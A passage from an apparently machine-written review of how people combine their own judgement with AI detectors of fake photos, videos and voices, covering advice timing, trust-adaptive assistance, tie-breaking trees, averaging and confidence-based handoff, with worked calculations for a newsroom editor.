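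Training can instead improve people's own judgement, which they weigh against the detector's verdict. In addition to Guo and colleagues' face training, Pal (2026) reports in *What happens when AI detectors fail?* that structured training helps people identify fake faces. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell and colleagues, 2025) found that frequent users recognise AI-generated text accurately, so informal practice may help too. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, based on what a model had learned. Participants called the tutorials useful but could not see why particular words pointed to deception.

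Better judgement can change how an editor should respond to an alarm. In the earlier example, with a 10% base rate, a photograph that the detector flags is still 53% likely to be synthetic if the editor thinks it is real. Suppose training raises the editor's hit rate from 60% to 80% and lowers the false positive rate from 30% to 20%. If the editor's errors remain independent of the detector's, the probability drops to 33%, and the editor should now overrule an alarm they should previously have accepted.

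### Assistance that adapts to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested changing the AI's behaviour as people's trust in it rose and fell. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. After each of 30 cases, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

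The AI gave reasons for its answer when people's trust was low and reasons against the answer when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. The explanations reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so people were not simply following the AI more or less in every case. Pausing the interaction when trust was high reduced overreliance, but pauses did not help with underreliance. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public.

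The system needs an estimate of how much a person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants how much they trusted the system after every case, because their predictions from behaviour alone were too inaccurate to use. Participants also saw the right answer after every case, which affected their trust, but an editor doesn't get that feedback.

### When the true answer seldom arrives

Participants in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues also got feedback after every case, so the results may be too optimistic about detectors. Li and Steyvers' participants saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. An editor who finds out whether a photograph is authentic in only one case out of 50 would have to handle 2,500 photographs to see 50 outcomes.

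Experience can also mislead when a detector's errors come to light more often than its correct flags. Suppose a detector flags 100 photographs as fake and is right about 90 of them. If five of the ten photographers whose real pictures were flagged complain, and the newsroom confirms five of the 90 fakes, the detector will have been wrong in half the cases the editor knows about. The editor would then trust it far too little, despite having learned correctly from every case they saw.

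A newsroom can partly solve this problem by testing the detector on photographs whose origin it already knows. If the detector flags 10 of 200 pictures by the newsroom's own photographers, its false positive rate on such pictures is probably between 3% and 9%. The share of fakes it catches is harder to measure, because fakes made for the test may be easier to catch than those someone chose to deceive the newsroom.

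## Trials that change the order of judgement or combine judgements separately

A newsroom can also change whether and when its staff see a detector's verdict on a picture. They might see it before looking at the picture, only after forming an opinion, or never. If they never see it, the newsroom could combine their opinion with the verdict by a fixed rule.

### Flags before or after the clip

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested the timing of algorithmic feedback with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show. In the final round, two contestants briefly discuss a jackpot, which averages more than £13,000, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants nearly always say they will split, but 46% steal.

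In the first experiment, 615 people each watched 20 of these conversations and predicted what one contestant would do. They were right 53.5% of the time. Telling some of them the contestant's real choice after every prediction did not make them more accurate. An algorithm that used facial expressions, voice, words and details such as age was right 65.6% of the time.

In the second experiment, three groups watched the same 20 clips. Two of the groups saw flags on four clips, two marking the contestant as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were right, but participants did not know how accurate the algorithm was. One of these groups saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it afterwards, when entering a prediction. The last column of the table shows accuracy averaged over the two kinds of flagged clip.

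| Group | People | Predicted chance of stealing, "unlikely" clips | Predicted chance of stealing, "likely" clips | Right about flagged clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 204 | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52% |
| Flag before the clip | 202 | 26.7% | 64.7% | 64% |
| Flag after the clip | 191 | 36.3% | 52.5% | 55% |

Early flags moved predictions much further than late ones, and only early flags reliably improved accuracy. People who saw the flags first would still have done better by copying them, which would have made them right 75% of the time. The advantage of seeing flags first may be slightly overstated, because this group was about three points more accurate even on clips without flags, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

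Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In their account, someone who has just read "very likely to steal" watches for signs of dishonesty, while someone who has already formed an opinion judges the flag against it. Afterwards, 71% of those who saw flags first said they had trusted the algorithm or combined its advice with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw them second. The two groups thought the flags about equally accurate and spent about as long on each clip, so neither greater trust nor less effort explains the result. Anchoring on whichever opinion came first could explain it just as well.

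The researchers also list 13 earlier studies. Algorithmic advice affected decisions in all nine studies where it came before people judged, and had little or no effect in the four where it came afterwards. But the studies differ in much besides timing. The late-advice group includes restaurant inspectors and judges passing sentence, and one of its studies tested whether patients would accept a medical AI in place of a human provider, not how people use advice. Late advice can also have a large effect. Fu and Hanaki's students gave GPT-4 a weight of 0.59 after answering alone, and Groh and colleagues' participants improved by seven points when they saw a program's estimate after their first answer.

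### More reliance and better decisions

Greater reliance on a detector improves decisions only if the detector is more accurate than the person. On a yes-or-no question, the two disagree only when exactly one of them is right. If a change in how people see the verdict raises the share of disagreements in which they switch to it by k, equally for right and wrong verdicts, then

change in accuracy = k × (detector's accuracy − person's accuracy)

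On the flagged *Golden Balls* clips the gap was 75 − 52 = 23 points, so getting people to switch in an extra 50 of every 100 disagreements (k = 0.5) would add about 12 points, roughly the gain from early flags over no flags. The same change in timing would add nothing if the detector were only as good as the viewer, and would make judgements worse if the detector were worse.

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a test of whether the timing of AI advice affects how well people detect deepfakes. A large online sample received the advice either while making each decision or after a first evaluation. The advice improved detection, but its timing did not affect performance. The researchers' model suggests that people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed according to how good they expected it to be. The early-advice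 condition was weaker than the one in the *Golden Balls* experiment, because viewers who see a video and a verdict together may form an impression before reading the verdict.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. Participants saw its answer beside the photographs, only if they asked for it, or only if it contradicted the answer they had already given. Overall performance did not differ significantly in any experiment. People who had already answered were less likely to follow contradictory advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Those who asked for the AI's answer followed it more than those who saw it automatically, as the buyers of lie-detection verdicts did.

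In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) gave physicians AI advice either with the clinical information or after a first diagnosis, and gave a third group no advice. Physicians without advice did worst. Those who received advice after a first diagnosis did best. They also studied the case more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

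The results may differ because physicians could check the AI's reasoning against medical knowledge, while the face-matching participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", sometimes with a similarity score. An editor looking at a convincing fake and a percentage is more like the face-matching participants. Judging first would probably make the editor rely less on the detector without making its errors easier to spot, much as cognitive forcing did in the nutrition experiment. That helps only if the detector is less accurate than the editor.

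### Judging separately and breaking ties

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. People never see the AI's verdicts, so they do not need to recognise its errors. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The result is always the majority view of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two judgements differ.

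Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using 10 existing datasets, with about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people on medical images, reviews, headlines, deepfakes and the chance of re-arrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without help, calculated what the tree would have decided, and compared this with the decisions people made when AI advised them. A real tie-breaker would know that two judges had already disagreed, which might change how they judge.

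The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 percentage points (interval 3.7 to 5.3). Its advantage in individual datasets ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and the interval included zero in four of them.

The difference came from how each method settled disagreements. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people adopted the AI's advice in 34% of cases, while the tie-breaker chose the right answer in 71%. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their answer in 80% of cases, while the tie-breaker was right in 47%, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The tree did worse when the AI erred, but the AI was right 77% of the time.

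### A worked example of the model

Berger and colleagues explain these results with a model that needs four numbers. Let p be a person's accuracy alone and a the AI's. R is the share of right opposing advice that people adopt, and W the share of wrong opposing advice. Then

accuracy with advice = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − W) + (1 − p) × a × R

accuracy of the tree = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

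In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The formulas assume that everyone's errors are independent and that the two people are equally skilled.

Suppose an editor judges 70% of pictures correctly and a detector judges 80% correctly. Both are right on 56% of pictures, only the editor on 14%, and only the detector on 24%. If the editor follows advice at the rates in the pooled data, she keeps her correct answer on 80% of the 14% and switches to the detector's correct answer on 34% of the 24%, so she ends up right on 56 + 11.2 + 8.2 = 75.4% of pictures. With the tree, a colleague who is right 70% of the time settles the 38% on which the editor and detector disagree, which brings the total to 56 + 26.6 = 82.6%.

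Signal detection theory separates the two reasons the advised editor does worse. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve.

ability to tell right advice from wrong: d′ = z(R) − z(W)

reluctance to accept advice: c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)]

With R = 0.34 and W = 0.20, z(R) is −0.41 and z(W) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63. A d′ of zero would mean that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, so these people distinguished the two only weakly. The positive c means that they rejected most advice of both kinds. The next table applies the same R and W to editors of different skill, with a detector that is right 80% of the time.

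| Editor alone | Editor with advice | Tree | Pictures needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 70% | 47% |
| 70% | 75% | 83% | 38% |
| 85% | 86% | 93% | 29% |

### When the judges are close to guessing

In the first row of the table, the tree does better than the advised editor but 10 points worse than the detector alone. It follows from the formula that the tree beats the detector only when

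(p / (1 − p))² > a / (1 − a)

Two people who are each right 55% of the time can improve a detector only if it is right less than about 60% of the time. Two who are each right 70% of the time can improve any detector that is right less than about 84% of the time.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of "explained" advice. It did worse than three of them, all from Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, where unaided people scored 51.1% and the program 87%. People who were told the program's verdict and its accuracy, with no explanation, beat the tree by 6.0 points. Those who saw a heat map of influential words beat it by 4.1 points, and those who saw example reviews beat it by about one point, which could be chance.

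However, three of the tree's 11 wins in these comparisons are uninformative, because they were over people who saw explanations but never the program's verdict.

The model predicts this kind of failure. Suppose the editor who is right 55% of the time is no better than before at telling right advice from wrong (d′ = 0.43), but leans toward accepting advice as strongly as people in the pooled data leaned against it. That editor would adopt 80% of right advice and 66% of wrong advice, and score 77%, compared with 70% for the tree. When the detector is much better than its users, making them more willing to follow it can help more than protecting their independence.

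Berger and colleagues treat near-chance judges as an exception and expect the tree to do better in almost all practical uses by trained people such as dermatologists. But near-chance accuracy is common in judgements of authenticity. The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 55.5%.

If the tree combined the example detector used earlier (90% hits, 5% false positives) with two editors who each caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 30% of authentic pictures, it would catch 79% of fakes and wrongly flag 11% of authentic pictures. That is worse than the detector on both counts, because a majority vote gives every judge the same weight regardless of skill. Fakes are also rarer in practice than in these experiments. If 10% of photographs were synthetic, 44% of the tree's "synthetic" verdicts would be right, compared with 67% of the detector's.

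### Deepfakes and the cost of ties

The most direct test on synthetic media uses the deepfake dataset from Groh and colleagues' experiment. The tree was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than advised people (interval 1.1 to 7.8). Advised participants in the original experiment were right about 73% of the time, so the tree would reach about 78%, the same as the program's own accuracy on those videos. When Berger and colleagues divided participants by their skill without help, the tree's advantage was 8.4 points for the weakest third, 4.0 for the middle third and 0.9 for the strongest third, where the difference could be due to chance.

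The tree needed a second person for 42% of the deepfake videos, 49% of the hotel reviews and between 20% and 48% of the items in each of the other datasets. Whatever the detector's accuracy, this share approaches half as the first judge's accuracy falls towards chance, so the tree adds the most work where people's judgements are least useful. A newsroom that uses the detector to screen its inbox would also need somebody to judge every picture, including the 933 out of 1,000 that nobody checked in the earlier example.

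The results depend heavily on who breaks the tie. The weakest third of judges did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the strongest third than with advice. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, all three groups of first judges did one to three points worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping scarce experts for disagreements.

When an editor and a detector disagree about a photograph, an investigation, such as a call to the photographer, could break the tie. If investigations are right 95% of the time, the editor who is right 55% of the time and the 80% detector would together reach 89%. Most of the gain over the detector alone comes from the investigations. Investigating the same share of pictures (47%) at random and accepting the detector's verdict on the rest would reach 87%, because this editor's disagreement is only a weak sign that the detector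 is wrong.

### Averaging several people with a detector

Averaging judges' probability estimates takes into account how sure each judge is, which a majority vote ignores. If an editor puts the chance that a picture is synthetic at 30%, a colleague at 40% and a detector at 92%, the vote is two to one for "authentic", but the average chance that it is synthetic is 54%. A simple average still gives the detector only a third of the weight, which is too little if it is much more accurate than the people.

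Averaging helps most when the judges make different mistakes. People and detectors tended to make opposite errors on Postiglione and colleagues' test videos, and combining the two improved detection. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies of face matching in which combining people's similarity ratings with an algorithm's was more accurate than either alone. In one, a single trained facial examiner and an algorithm together made no errors. Groh and colleagues' crowd averages also beat the program, but those participants had already seen its estimates, so their opinions were not independent of it.

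It takes many people to make up for weak individual judgement. If each person is right 55% of the time, a majority would need about 70 independent people to be right 80% of the time. People's judgements in real crowds are also not independent. In Pavão's experiment, people judged the hardest image correctly only 26% of the time, and polling more people about such an image makes a wrong majority more likely.

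To keep staff's judgements separate from a detector's, a newsroom has to hide the detector's score until staff have recorded their own answers. Asking them to ignore the score is not enough. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people's decisions about faces reflected an AI's judgement even after they were told to ignore it.

### Letting the more confident party decide

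Another rule leaves each decision to the person or the AI, whichever is more confident. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this rule on cloned voices. The system is designed for call centres, such as a bank's. When a call seems suspicious, the employee asks the caller to do something that voice-cloning software reproduces badly, such as whispering or speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. With the ten best requests, a detector's AUROC rose to 88.7%, compared with 56.0% on ordinary speech.

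The researchers then tested people on a harder set of recordings, half of them fake.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who see the machine's verdict | 79.4% |
| People when they are sure, the machine when they are not | 84.5% |
| Machine alone | 87.7% |

Handing uncertain cases to the machine worked better than giving people advice, but the machine alone did better still. Under the shared rule, people decided the 56% of cases they felt sure about and the machine decided the other 44%. If the machine was as accurate on its share as it was overall, people were right about 82% of the time on theirs, so the machine would have done better on those cases too. Mittal and colleagues describe human intuition and machine precision as complementary, but this is true only in the sense that the machine improved on people. They left people in charge because they considered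 that important in telephone calls.

When the machine's verdict was right, it led listeners to correct their errors in 45.4% of cases, and when it was wrong, it led them into error in 29.8%. If these are switching rates, d′ is 0.41, almost the same as in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. These listeners accepted more advice than the people in that data, but they were no better at telling which advice to accept.

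The rule also depends on people being more confident when they are right. Ivory and colleagues found that people judging voices were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so an employee listening to ordinary speech might keep the wrong cases. Requests that make a cloned voice audibly break down may give people better reason to be confident.

Reversing the rule, so that people judge the cases where the program's confidence is low, would help only if people judge those cases better than the program does. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, people did worse than the lie-detection program on the statements that were hardest for it.

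A detector's confidence also has to be on the same scale as a person's. The video detector that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested scored many real videos as almost certainly fake, so a rule that follows the more confident party would often overrule viewers who were right. If calibration shows that a score of 92% means a 60% chance that a picture is synthetic, then an editor who is 70% sure that the picture is real, and who is right 70% of the time when that sure, should decide.
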